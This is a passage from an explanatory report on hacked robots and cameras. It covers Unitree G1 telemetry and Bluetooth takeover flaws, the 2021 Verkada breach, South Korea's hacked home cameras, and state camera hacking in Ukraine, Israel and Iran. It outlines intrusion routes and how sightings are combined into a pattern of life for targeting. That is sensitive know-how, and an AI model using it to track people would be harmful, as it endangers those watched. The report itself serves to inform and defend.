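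The ten-minute recording from 9 September 2025 contained status messages of about 4.5 kilobytes, which the robot was set to send every 300 seconds. Each message listed the battery's charge and temperature, the body's angle, the joints' positions and temperatures, and the running programs, with the processing power and memory they used. The robot connected to two servers within seconds of starting up. The study placed both servers in China and found no request for the owner's consent and no way to opt out.

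According to the study's summary, the robot also transmitted sound, images and spatial data, but the recorded messages contain none of these. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a shorter companion paper, describes the microphone, camera and laser scanner as possible surveillance channels, but says its "limited telemetry inspection" could not confirm this. The robot had the sensors and software to stream video, but nobody has shown that it streamed any to Unitree.

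The study's own numbers make continuous video unlikely. It reports that the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server during the ten minutes:

*187,378 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits per second*

An ordinary mobile phone call uses several times that, and even poor video needs around a hundred times as much. The study also reports a rate of 1.03 million bits per second to the same server. That would be enough for low-quality video, but the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes in ten minutes at that rate. The higher figure may be the connection's speed during short bursts. The bytes counted could still have included a photograph or a page of text, and the count excludes the robot's separate voice-chat connection. The companion paper says transcripts of conversations could be sent over that connection, but does not report capturing any.

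There are other reasons for caution. Alias Robotics sells security for robots, and the study recommends a type of AI security tool that the company develops. The study also says the G1 has no hard-coded secrets, although it reports an encryption key that is the same on every G1. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an assessment from the Czech Technical University, notes that the public evidence comes mainly from the two papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale. Both papers describe the same ten-minute recording, so together they provide one measurement of one robot.

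### Unitree's reply

Unitree responded on 29 September 2025. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the customer sets this up. A connected robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and "health status", to servers in Singapore or the customer's country. Unitree said it collected no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

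Battery temperatures and joint positions could reasonably count as health status, so Unitree's reply is consistent with most of what Alias Robotics recorded. The two sides disagree about where the data goes. Settings printed in the study list one server for China and another for everywhere else, which fits Unitree's account, but they do not show where the second server is. The two sides also disagree about consent, since an owner who connects a robot to Wi-Fi to use an app has not obviously agreed to 288 status reports a day.

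CIIRC points out that the motor and movement data in those reports, collected over a long period, can still show how people use a robot and, indirectly, how a building is laid out. If a laboratory's G1 is active until 2 a.m. every night for a month, that suggests a deadline. Unitree could learn this from the robot's normal reports, and so could anyone who broke into the servers that store them.

### What an intruder could take

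An intruder who controls a G1 can access more data than the robot sends to Unitree. The study found more than 40 streams of data moving between the robot's internal programs, including sound from its microphones, colour and depth images, three-dimensional maps and its location. The companion paper adds that this internal traffic is unencrypted, so someone on the same local network could intercept it without taking over the robot.

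On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a way to take control of Unitree robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The weakness was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. As with Ecovacs, the robots all shared the same keys. They also did not check the information they received during setup, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could make them run commands with full control of the system.

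The researchers warned that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots nearby and infect them too. Their published demonstration took over a robot but only restarted it, and did not show the infection spreading. Makris also described how an attacker could hide a program that sends data out and blocks later updates. He was particularly worried about Nottinghamshire Police in England, which was testing a Go2. He said the force had ignored his attempts to warn it.

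A robot can also give an intruder access to its maker's systems. Alias Robotics ran an AI hacking tool on its G1, and the tool found credentials for Unitree's cloud that any program on the robot could read. The server rejected a connection without credentials. The researchers chose not to log in with the ones they had found, so it is unknown whether a credential from one G1 would give access to other customers' robots, as one from a Shark vacuum did.

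Owners need different defences against the maker and the intruder. A firewall that blocks the robot's internet traffic stops the status reports, but an attacker nearby can still connect over Bluetooth. Fixing the Bluetooth flaw would keep that attacker out but wouldn't stop the reports. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, but told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

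### Unitree's robots since 2025

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public after it stopped replying in July. In its September statement, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. A year later, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* relayed a report that independent researchers had still not documented a public update for the Bluetooth flaw. The article also says Alias Robotics alleged regular transmission of audio and video, but omits the companion paper's statement that it could not confirm this.

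Researchers have continued to find similar problems in Unitree robots. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that an outsider could alter a Unitree software update and the robot would still accept it. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take full control of the G1's education model, one of which starts over Bluetooth. The Hacker News could not verify which software versions fix them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another critical flaw in the Go2, published in October, with no known attacks.

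The US government has responded by restricting imports. In July 2026, the FCC (2026), the country's communications regulator, added foreign-made mobile robots to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC named no company, but Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* says reporting on the decision points to the Go1 service and the 2025 Bluetooth flaw. Quartz (2026) reports that the ban applies only to new models. Americans can keep using the Unitree robots they already own, which still depend on Unitree for repairs.

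## Verkada's business cameras, 2021, and South Korea's home cameras, 2025

The Ecovacs intrusions left little public evidence. Two hacks of fixed cameras are better documented because the US government investigated one and South Korean police the other. In March 2021, intruders used a single support account to open cameras made by Verkada, a California company that sells security systems to businesses. In November 2025, South Korean police announced that four suspects had hacked about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses, and that two of them had sold sexual footage.

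### An account that could open any camera

Verkada's customers watch live and saved video from their cameras through a website called Command. Verkada's staff could also access customers' cameras for routine work. For example, if a customer's video was too dark, the support team would run a script to adjust the cameras' exposure, according to Verkada's *Summary* of the incident. The server that ran these scripts held administrator credentials.

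That server was misconfigured and exposed to the internet. The intruders found the credentials on it and used them to log in to a support website that let them act as a customer's own user. Verkada (2021) said in an early statement that the credentials let them bypass its authorisation system, including two-factor authentication. A strong customer password therefore gave no protection against this attack, because the intruders never had to use the customer's login.

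Cloudflare, an internet services company, used Verkada's cameras. Its *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* dates the first unauthorised access to 14:51 UTC on 8 March. Verkada learned of the breach at about 18:00 the next day and shut the intruders out within two hours. They had gone unnoticed for at least 27 hours. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), the intruder told the news media, and Verkada found out when a journalist asked for comment.

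The Justice Department brought the case for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The complaint alleges that two firms had already warned Verkada about its security. In December 2020, somebody installed malware on another of its servers, and Verkada did not know until Amazon, which hosts its cloud, noticed more than two weeks later. The firm that investigated advised Verkada to stop sharing accounts and improve its alerts. It could not tell whether the intruder had taken data, because Verkada had not kept adequate logs. In February 2021, a second firm reported serious gaps, including in the control of administrator accounts.

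### How many cameras the intruders viewed

The account could open more than 150,000 live cameras. Verkada says the intruders may have viewed 4,530 of them, or about 3%. It counted 97 affected customers out of roughly 6,000. For 29 of those customers, the breach exposed only image files on the support server.

The figure of 4,530 cameras is an upper limit because it includes any camera that sent even a small preview picture to an intruder's browser. Verkada's logs were too limited to show exactly how much live video the intruders accessed, but its worst-case estimate is that cameras were open for an average of 11 minutes each, with a median of four. If that average covers all 4,530 cameras, the total is about 830 hours of video in little more than a day, so much of it probably played in a grid of pictures that nobody was watching closely.

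Verkada's account and the U.S. Department of Justice's conflict in places. Verkada says the intruders viewed no camera for more than 90 minutes, while the Justice Department says they viewed some for "upwards of 90 minutes". The Justice Department also lists password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords, among the stolen data, but Verkada says it found no evidence that the intruders reached the place where it stores them. This second difference is hard to explain because the Justice Department attributes its list to Verkada's own internal investigation.

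Viewing time is a poor measure of the harm. The intruders saw patients in psychiatric hospitals, some of them in bed, as well as women's health clinics, young children at play and prisoners in their cells. A glance is enough to show that a person recognised in a psychiatric ward is probably being treated there.

The attackers took more ordinary footage from other companies. Okta's *A CSO’s perspective on the recent Verkada cyber attack* (2021) reports that they spent eight minutes accessing the login company's cameras and downloaded saved video of its office entrances. They also took recordings of a front door and a lift from Cloudflare.

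The intruders also claimed to have reached Okta's corporate network. Okta replied that Verkada's support tools can send commands to a camera, so sending them did not require hacking Okta. Verkada found that the intruders had sent basic commands to 25 cameras at six organisations, but saw no sign that they had moved from the cameras into customers' other systems.

The intruders also stole floor plans and Wi-Fi credentials, which would have been more useful to a burglar or spy than the video. Verkada says they may also have accessed the badge credentials that open doors at eight organisations. No one has publicly reported a physical break-in that used this material, although customers did report more phishing attempts afterwards.

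### Searching the footage for a person

A building with 50 cameras that keeps recordings for 30 days holds 36,000 hours of footage, and someone looking for one employee could spend years watching it. Verkada sold a feature called People Analytics that removes most of this work. It gives customers high-resolution images of the people their cameras have recorded, lets them filter those people by gender or clothing colour, and can search for a particular face. A security guard can use it to trace a thief through a shop, but an intruder could also use it to build a person's pattern of life.

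The intruders used it to search for images of people 15 times, in five organisations, by Verkada's count. In four of those organisations, the results may have included text labels that customers had attached to a person's image, and a label could be a name. Neither Verkada nor the Justice Department says whom the intruders were looking for. The support account already let the intruders act as the customer's user, so they could run the searches without a further break-in.

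Verkada's report gives no indication that one search could cover every customer, so someone looking for a particular person would probably have needed to know or guess which organisation had filmed them.

### A fine for emails and 20 years of security duties

Verkada agreed in August 2024 to pay a $2.95 million penalty over its marketing emails, not for the breach. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) states that the penalty is for violations of the CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on commercial email. Verkada had sent more than 30 million marketing emails in three years, and the government alleged that it ignored requests to unsubscribe. SecurityInfoWatch's *FTC fines Verkada for $2.9M for violating CAN-SPAM Act* reports that this was the largest penalty the FTC had obtained under that law.

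The government alleged that Verkada had failed to protect footage and customer data, and had misled buyers about how secure its products were. It also accused the company of falsely claiming to comply with US health privacy rules and with a framework for moving personal data out of Europe. Separately from the breach, it alleged that employees and an investor had posted favourable reviews without disclosing their connection to the company. Verkada settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

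The order imposes duties rather than a fine for the security failings. Verkada must run a security programme for 20 years and limit each employee's access to what the job requires. Staff must use a second proof of identity that resists phishing to reach personal data. The company must also monitor its network for unusual activity, encrypt personal information, test for vulnerabilities every four months and hire an independent assessor every two years. These duties address the causes of the breach fairly directly, but they do not require Verkada to record less or delete footage sooner. An intruder who got past the new controls could still find a large amount of footage.

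Verkada (2021) had promised some of this within days of the breach, including a review of staff access and better tools for customers to see who had viewed their data. But in July 2021, an outside assessor found that faulty authorisation checks let an attacker retrieve video belonging to other organisations. The Justice Department does not mention any victims of this flaw. DJI and SharkNinja later made the same kind of mistake with their vacuums.

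### South Korea's 120,000 cameras

The South Korean suspects had no master account, but according to Digital Today, the cameras they accessed used simple passwords. These were IP cameras, which connect directly to the internet so that owners can check them by phone. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IP 카메라 대규모 해킹에 집에서도 불안한 한국인들* (2025) includes an interview with Kim Ha-eun, a mother whose home shows why such cameras are common, though she was not identified as a victim. She had five, including one in each child's bedroom, so that she could see her children when she stepped out to buy groceries.

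The Asia Business Daily's *120,000 IP Cameras Hacked and Footage Sold* (2025) gives the police's figures for each suspect. The dollar amounts use the exchange rate in Yoon's *120,000 private cameras hacked, used to record sexual content* (2025).

| Suspect | Cameras hacked | Videos made | Payment received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 63,000 | 545 | 35 million won ($23,800) in cryptocurrency |
| B | about 70,000 | 648 | 18 million won (about $12,200) in cryptocurrency |
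| C | 15,000 | None sold or shared | None |
| D | 136 | None sold or shared | None |

The four camera counts add up to about 148,000, which is 28,000 more than the police's total. The most likely explanation is that some cameras were counted more than once. Financial News (2025) reports that the police do not think the suspects were working together, so different suspects may have hacked the same cameras independently. Jo (2025), in *How IP cameras become South Korea's quiet privacy risk*, quotes a police official who said that a hacked camera is often targeted repeatedly.

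The hacking did not take much expertise. Jo reports that only one of the four had a background in information technology, and that the others were unemployed, self-employed or office workers. Police say that this type of hacking often relies on guessed passwords and outdated software. Some cheap cameras have no password.

### The trade in intimate footage

Suspects A and B sold 1,193 videos to a website based abroad for a total of 53 million won, or about $30 per video. They had broken into roughly 110 cameras for every video they made, so they earned 27 cents per camera. Earning so little makes sense only if breaking into another camera costs almost nothing.

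According to TechCentral.ie, the pair supplied more than 60% of the illegal content uploaded to the site in the previous year. If they uploaded all 1,193 of their videos that year, other people uploaded fewer than 800. Police also arrested three people suspected of buying or viewing the footage, and were working with foreign agencies to identify the site's operator. Arresting the pair removed two of the site's main suppliers but did not close the market, because the site also carried videos of victims in other countries.

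Korea JoongAng Daily describes the 1,193 videos as those found so far, and reports concern that many more remain undiscovered. But that number is exactly the total A and B produced, so little can be inferred from it about footage from anyone else. It also excludes footage the suspects watched or stored but didn't sell. The government promised to have the videos deleted and blocked, and offered victims legal, medical and counselling support, but a deletion order can't remove a copy saved on a buyer's computer.

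The Asia Business Daily's *Security Expert Who Invaded Privacy of 400,000 Households Sentenced to 4 Years* describes a similar, earlier case in South Korea. In 2021, an information security expert who had appeared on television hacked the control panels on the walls of homes in 638 apartment complexes and tried to sell private videos. No verdict has been widely reported in the case of the four camera suspects.

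### New passwords for new cameras

The government announced its response on 7 December 2025. It planned to work with telecoms companies to trace the owners of the vulnerable cameras and advise them to change their passwords. It also promised a law requiring hospitals, swimming pools and postnatal care centres to use cameras with security certificates. Ministries conceded that progress on the government's November 2024 plan had been slow.

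South Korea soon introduced a binding password rule. *Korea RRA Introduces New Password Security Requirements for IP Cameras* (2025), by the product certification consultancy GCA Global, reports that the country's radio regulator amended its technical standards on 22 December, with effect from 21 June 2026. A camera password must have at least eight characters drawn from three types, such as capitals, lower-case letters and numbers, or at least ten drawn from two.

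This should end passwords such as "1234" on new cameras. People can still choose weak ones, since "Password1" meets the requirements for length and variety. The rule applies when manufacturers design and make a camera, so it does not by itself protect cameras already in use. The government said it would consult manufacturers about adding the feature to existing products. In April 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Beware of IP Camera Hacking* reported that the privacy regulator was starting a campaign to persuade owners to change their passwords.

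Certification has so far had little effect. Jo reports that it was voluntary and cost 60 million to 200 million won, and that only 13 of about 3,000 domestic makers of connected devices applied in the first half of 2025. Chinese companies made nearly 80% of the IP cameras sold in the country, and none of them had the certificate.

### Publicity and profit

The Verkada intruders wanted publicity. They told reporters that they meant to expose the dangers of mass surveillance, according to Fortune (2021), and one of them, the Swiss hacker Tillie Kottmann, gave an interview to the Associated Press. To get publicity they had to reveal the break-in, so it lasted less than two days. It was still a serious intrusion on the patients and prisoners they watched, who had no say in the protest.

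An intruder who wants money has the opposite incentive. The South Korean sellers could earn more by staying longer, and they needed their victims to keep behaving normally in front of the camera. They sold the footage itself rather than using it for reconnaissance, whereas states that hack street cameras in wartime want information for a further act. An intruder's purpose also affects which footage they look for. A picture of an office lobby was enough for the Verkada intruders' purposes, but a seller of sexual footage needs cameras in private rooms.

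The technical flaw did not determine the attackers' motive in either case. Someone who wanted to sell footage could have found Verkada's support server first, and would have had access to recordings from hospitals and clinics and to software for picking people out of them. Verkada did not notice the intruders for more than a day, and there is no reason to think it would have noticed a quieter intruder sooner.

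### Why one remedy would not fix both

| Remedy | Verkada's cameras | South Korea's cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Owners choose strong passwords | No protection, because the intruders bypassed customers' logins | Blocks password guessing |
| The maker limits its staff's access | Greatly reduces what one stolen account can open | No protection against a guessed password |
| Somebody shuts the intruder out | Verkada can do it for every customer at once | Each owner may have to act |

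Limiting staff access could have greatly reduced the number of cameras exposed at Verkada. The company had more than 150,000 cameras and about 6,000 customers, an average of around 25 cameras each. If the support account had opened only the cameras of the customer who had asked for help, an intruder who stole it would have reached about 25 on average instead of all of them. A large customer would have had more cameras exposed, and support would have been slower because staff would have had to request access each time.

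Securing South Korea's home cameras by warning their owners requires many people to act. If warnings led owners to change the passwords on 70% of the 120,000 cameras, 36,000 would remain open. Many owners may not know their camera has a password they can change. The more dependable fix is for the manufacturer to refuse weak passwords from the start and block repeated guesses.

A maker could enforce both of these by routing every camera through its own cloud, but that would bring back the risk of a breach like Verkada's. Many IP cameras in South Korea already upload footage to cloud servers, often run by foreign companies. Kim Yong-dae, a security professor at KAIST, told Jo that compromising one such server can expose huge amounts of footage at once. A maker that takes over protecting its customers' logins therefore also has to restrict its own logins.

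## Hacked street cameras in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East

Russia and Ukraine have hacked cameras for reconnaissance since 2022, and Israel and Iran have hacked each other's. Officials link some of the pictures to missile strikes and killings, which are far more serious harms than those in the earlier cases. The evidence is also harder to check, because it comes mostly from intelligence services, security companies and unnamed officials, who seldom publish the material behind their conclusions.

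### Cameras on the routes into Ukraine

In May 2025, 21 agencies from 11 countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Poland, issued a joint warning about Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to CISA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies*, the unit had been trying to hack internet-connected cameras on a large scale since at least March 2022. The agencies thought it had probably used private cameras near border crossings, military installations and railway stations to track supplies entering Ukraine. It also used legitimate public services such as traffic cameras, which don't need to be hacked if a city already shows their images online.

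The agencies calculated each country's share of the attempts from a sample of more than 10,000 cameras that the unit had targeted. The table compares those shares with the number of cameras directly reachable from the internet in July 2026, according to *Inside Russia’s Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign* by Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells the results.

| Country | Share of the GRU unit's attempts | Cameras reachable from the internet |
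|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 81.0% | 60,487 |
| Romania | 9.9% | 64,789 |
| Poland | 4.0% | 57,534 |
| Hungary | 2.8% | 18,235 |
| Slovakia | 1.7% | 10,453 |
| Others | 0.6% | |

Romania had slightly more reachable cameras than Ukraine but received about an eighth as many attempts. The two columns come from different years, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the unit chose cameras by location instead of trying whatever it could find. Nearly all the attempts outside Ukraine were in the four NATO countries on its border.

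The unit tried factory-set passwords and guessed others. The agencies do not say how many of the 10,000 cameras it targeted it actually got into.

The same unit also targeted accounts at transport companies. Some of these accounts held details of aid shipments to Ukraine, including the sender, the route, the train or ship number and the cargo. The agencies think the two campaigns are likely connected. The unit could use the shipping records to learn what was due to cross the border and the cameras at the crossing to see when it did.

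### From a picture to an attack

In July 2026, the Netherlands' civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, reported that at least one Russian intelligence service systematically breaks into cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries, and Ukraine (*Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden*, 2026). The Russian service uses image-recognition software to search the footage for military vehicles and their loads. In Ukraine, it has sometimes used cameras to locate soldiers, then used those locations in attempts to kill them and destroy their equipment.

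The Dutch services said this on the record, which makes it stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing. But they did not name a strike, a place or a date, so outsiders cannot check how much any camera contributed. They had not seen Russia use such information for military attacks outside Ukraine. The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks* notes that Moscow has repeatedly denied carrying out malicious cyber operations against Western countries.

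Dutch intelligence services found only a small number of hacked cameras along military routes in the Netherlands and warned the organisations running them, according to Paganini (2026), in *Dutch Intelligence Warns Russia Uses Hacked IP Cameras for Military Espionage*. The Dutch government also summoned the Russian ambassador, as The Public's *The Netherlands summoned the Russian ambassador over the hacking of CCTV cameras* reports. Censys notes that the Dutch services once hacked security cameras themselves to watch a Russian hacking group.

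Ukrainian officials warned in January 2024 that hackers linked to Russia had used security cameras in Kyiv to observe air defences and infrastructure targets, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Wall Street Journal investigated such hacking in *Video Cameras Are Everywhere—and Now They Are Being Hacked for War* (Michaels, Peled and Czerny, 2026). A Korean summary of that investigation, *軍 헬기 위치까지 추적"⋯전쟁 정보망 된 민간 CCTV* (정, 2026), describes the Kyiv devices as webcams in residential districts and says Russia wanted to find missile targets and improve its accuracy.

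Ukraine and its supporters have also used hacked cameras against Russia. In 2022, the pro-Ukrainian hacking group Team OneFist broke into cameras in occupied Crimea and tracked Russian military helicopters. 정 reports that the group gave Ukraine's armed forces information about a Russian air base that helped them attack it. According to a Telegraph report relayed by InternetUA's *Хакери з РФ стежили за постачанням зброї Україні біля баз НАТО* (2026), Ukrainian hackers have used Russian cameras to guide long-range strikes, including the first attack by an underwater drone on a Russian vessel at Novorossiysk.

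### Tehran's traffic cameras

On 28 February 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, at his offices near Pasteur Street in Tehran. *Inside the Plan to Kill Ali Khamenei* (Srivastava, 2026), published in the Financial Times two days later, reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. Two people familiar with the matter told Srivastava that the images were encrypted and sent to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel.

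The News' reprinted article *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026) says Israel used the cameras to watch senior officials' bodyguards and drivers as they came to work near Pasteur Street. One camera showed where the men liked to park their own cars. Israel compiled pattern-of-life files on them, which listed their home addresses, hours of duty, routes to work and, most usefully, whom they usually protected.

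The bodyguards were easier to study than the leader they guarded. A leader can stay indoors or change his plans at short notice, but his guards still have to drive to work and park.

A shorter retention period in Tehran would have made almost no difference, because Israel had been receiving the pictures for years.

### How sightings become a pattern of life

The Financial Times did not describe Israel's method in detail, but the general idea is to combine many pictures. One picture might show a car outside a building at 6:50 a.m. If the car arrives at about the same time on most weekdays, its driver probably works there, and the weekdays it doesn't appear show when the driver is off. Earlier pictures from other cameras show which way the car came and roughly where it started. If the car tends to be there on the same days as a particular official, the driver probably works for that official.

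Once that link is known, the guard's car becomes a clue to where the official is. The strength of the clue depends on how much more often the car appears when he is present:

*odds after a sighting = odds before × (chance of the sighting if he is there ÷ chance if he is not)*

Suppose an official is in his office on half of all working days, and a guard's car is outside on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. The odds that the official is in start at 1 to 1. Seeing the car multiplies them by 9, to 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. Also seeing the car of a second guard with the same habits would multiply the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%.

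The second step works only if the two guards come and go independently. Guards who share a rota tend to turn up together, so the second car would add much less evidence than calculated. A different kind of evidence, such as activity on a phone network, is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as the cameras. This helps to explain why Israel collected so many kinds of evidence. The traffic cameras were one of hundreds of streams of intelligence, according to The News.

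Staff could not track people across a whole city by eye. Tracking even one person used to require them to confirm each sighting and discard the mistaken ones, but software has automated much of that work. Israel also used social network analysis, a mathematical method for studying who is connected to whom, to go through billions of data points and find influential people it had overlooked. Berman (2026), in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, attributes most of the work to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which used AI tools that Israel had developed.

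### What came from phones and people

Israel had penetrated Iran's mobile phone networks too. On the morning of the strike, the networks and cameras together indicated that the meeting was going ahead and that senior officials were on their way. Israel also disrupted parts of about a dozen phone towers near Pasteur Street so that callers heard a busy signal, which stopped the bodyguards from receiving warnings.

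The CIA had a human source, which two people described to the Financial Times as "more concrete" than the electronic evidence. The CIA declined to comment. According to Berman, the New York Times reported that the CIA learned in advance that Khamenei planned to be at the compound on Saturday morning, and that the United States and Israel therefore delayed the start of the war from Friday night. Cameras that show who has arrived cannot show what someone plans to do the next day.

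The cameras therefore seem to have mattered most in the years of preparation and as a final check. No public evidence shows that the strike would have failed without them.

The account of the cameras comes entirely from unnamed officials. The Financial Times interviewed more than half a dozen current and former Israeli intelligence officials, but the two it named, Itai Shapira and Sima Shine, discussed Israel's approach to targeting and the history of its campaign against Iran, not the cameras. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* cites the Associated Press, whose own two anonymous sources said that hacked cameras were used to help plan the attack. This gives the account some support, though the two news organisations may have spoken to the same people. Israeli officials also have an interest in making Iran's leaders believe that they are under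 constant watch. The claim that Israel used Tehran's cameras is credible, but nobody has independently checked that it used "nearly all" of them.

A pattern of life becomes much less useful when a war starts, because people stop following their routines. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) gives the example of officials moving to underground bunkers once the bombs fall. Iran also shut down the internet across the country about four hours into the attack. Uren doubts that this was only a response to hacking, since Iran does the same during protests, but a shutdown may also block an enemy's view through hacked cameras.

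Cameras along supply routes stay useful for longer than cameras used to track officials, because an official can move to a bunker but an army at war still needs the same railways and border crossings. This is probably why Russia was still hacking cameras in the fifth year of its war in Ukraine.

### Iranian attempts on cameras in seven countries

*Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare*, published on 4 March 2026 by Check Point Research, part of the Israeli security company Check Point, describes a sharp rise in attempts to hack cameras beginning on 28 February, the first day of the war. Check Point attributed the attempts to Iran. They targeted only two brands, Hikvision and Dahua, in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Cyprus and Lebanon.

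Check Point identified the attackers by their combination of rented servers and commercial VPNs, which hide a user's location. Attributing attacks this way is common, but VPN companies have many customers, so the combination is stronger evidence than any single connection. Check Point believes that several groups linked to Iran use this combination, but it does not set out its evidence for the link.

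The study also lists earlier activity:

| Date in 2026 | Attempts on cameras | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 January | Israel and Qatar, with a wave in Iraqi Kurdistan | Protests peaked in Iran, which closed its airspace, reportedly expecting a US strike |
| 24 January | Israel | The US commander for the region visited Israel |
| Early February | Israel | Iran's leaders grew more worried about a US strike |
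| From 28 February | Israel, the Gulf states, Cyprus and Lebanon | The United States and Israel attacked Iran, which fired missiles and drones in reply |

Check Point concludes that the pattern is consistent with Iran using cameras to support missile operations. It suggests that a rise in hacking attempts might give early warning of a strike.

The timing is suggestive for the start of the war but much weaker evidence for the weeks before it, because tension was so high in January and early February that almost any date would have fallen close to an important event. Hackers also become busier in wartime for many reasons, and groups acting on their own would probably choose the same enemies as the Iranian military. A list of the cameras that Iran actually got into, matched against the times and places of its strikes, would be stronger evidence.

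The study counts attempted hacks, whether or not they succeeded. Camera makers had already issued updates for every flaw the attackers tried to exploit, so an up-to-date camera should have withstood these attempts.

According to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026), hackers broke into more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, some of them near strategic sites. 정 reports that Israeli authorities blame groups linked to Iran, and that the hacked devices included number-plate readers and cameras near military bases and places where troops assemble. The South Korean case involved far more cameras, 120,000, but one camera outside a base may be more useful to an army than thousands in living rooms.

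### Judging what a missile hit

An army that fires a missile at a distant city does not automatically know where it landed. Battle damage assessment means finding out what a strike hit and how much damage it did. The army uses this to decide whether to fire at the same target again and, if the missile missed, may learn how to correct its aim.

News footage often provides some of this information, so governments at war restrict it. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iran hacked security cameras in Jerusalem to see damage that Israel had censored from broadcasts, according to The News. Footage taken directly from a street camera bypasses censorship and shows the same place before and after a strike.

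In the best-known case from that war, an Iranian ballistic missile hit the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot. Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said at a conference in December 2025 that Iranian operatives had accessed a street camera overlooking the institute shortly before the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* reports his account, and Check Point Research also cites the case.

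Karadi is a named official with access to the investigation, so his account is better evidence than an anonymous briefing, although he works for one side in the conflict. It supports the claim that Iran was watching but does not establish that the camera helped the missile to hit. The institute is a large campus at a public address, so Iran did not need a camera to find it. Iran more likely used the camera to see the result of the strike.

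Iran also seems to have tried what Israel did in Tehran. Karadi said Iran had hacked parking and road cameras during the June war to track prominent Israelis in order to attack them. The Jerusalem Post does not report any resulting attack.

Check Point noticed the activity at the time. It said in a presentation that it began its research after a 1,200% rise in the targeting of Hikvision cameras in Israel during that war (Check Point, 2026). That is 13 times the earlier level, but the total could still be modest if there had been few attempts before.

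### Why a traffic camera suits an enemy

A city installs traffic cameras at the junctions and bridges that many vehicles have to use, and an attacker who wanted to follow vehicles would choose much the same places. "The adversary's already done the work for you," says Peter W. Singer, a military affairs researcher at New America, quoted by ASIS International. By hacking the city's cameras, the attacker avoids having to send agents to install equipment and risk having them caught.

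Hacking a camera is also cheaper than flying a drone or using a satellite, and harder to notice. A street camera films vehicles up close all day, whereas a satellite passes overhead and moves on.

Police cameras can be even more useful to an intruder, because they often analyse what they record, so the intruder does not need separate image-recognition software. Some send out a numerical description of each face along with the video, so that a computer can recognise a person even in a grainy picture. Matt Brown, a security researcher, told Scientific American that he had found more than 150 number-plate readers openly transmitting on the internet, including the plate, make and model of each passing car.

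The Tehran case shows how street cameras can be used against the government that installed them. Berman notes that the cameras are believed to be part of the system Iran uses to identify and pursue protesters. Attackers who hack such a system can use the same tracking to follow a bodyguard home.

Censys points out that even a privately owned camera, such as one at a petrol station, may help reveal a military transport route, because software can combine sightings from many places. AOTD's *Vaizdo stebėjimo kamerų pažeidžiamumo vertinimas ir praktinės rekomendacijos* (2026), advice from Lithuania's military intelligence service and two other agencies, explains that footage of ordinary activity at power plants, factories and waterworks shows how they operate and are guarded. By watching a site over a long period, an enemy can predict what will happen there and find its weak points.

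### What governments have advised and done

Most governments have advised owners on how to secure their cameras. The agencies that issued the 2025 joint warning told owners to install updates, replace cameras that no longer receive them, require a login to view video, and turn off remote access if they don't need it. Israel's cyber directorate urged homes and businesses to secure their cameras during the June 2025 war. In March 2026, Karadi said the directorate had blocked 50 attempts to hack cameras that could have led intruders deeper into networks.

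Ukrainian authorities have reportedly found about 40,000 risky cameras since the full-scale invasion in 2022 and either secured them or blocked access to them. In July 2026, Censys still counted about 60,000 Ukrainian cameras reachable from the internet. A reachable camera may still be well protected, and Censys found potentially exploitable flaws on about 4,100 of the systems running these cameras.

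Updates alone would leave many cameras exposed. Censys counted 45,386 reachable cameras in the Netherlands. Only about 4% ran on systems with a flaw that attackers were known to have used, and in many of those the flaw was in another program on the same system. The 4% figure excludes cameras with weak or stolen passwords, which updates do not fix.

The Dutch and Lithuanian advice also covers what a camera can see. AIVD and MIVD recommend pointing cameras away from transport routes, ports and loading areas where possible, blurring sensitive parts of the picture and removing location details from the video. These measures limit what an intruder can learn even after getting past the passwords.

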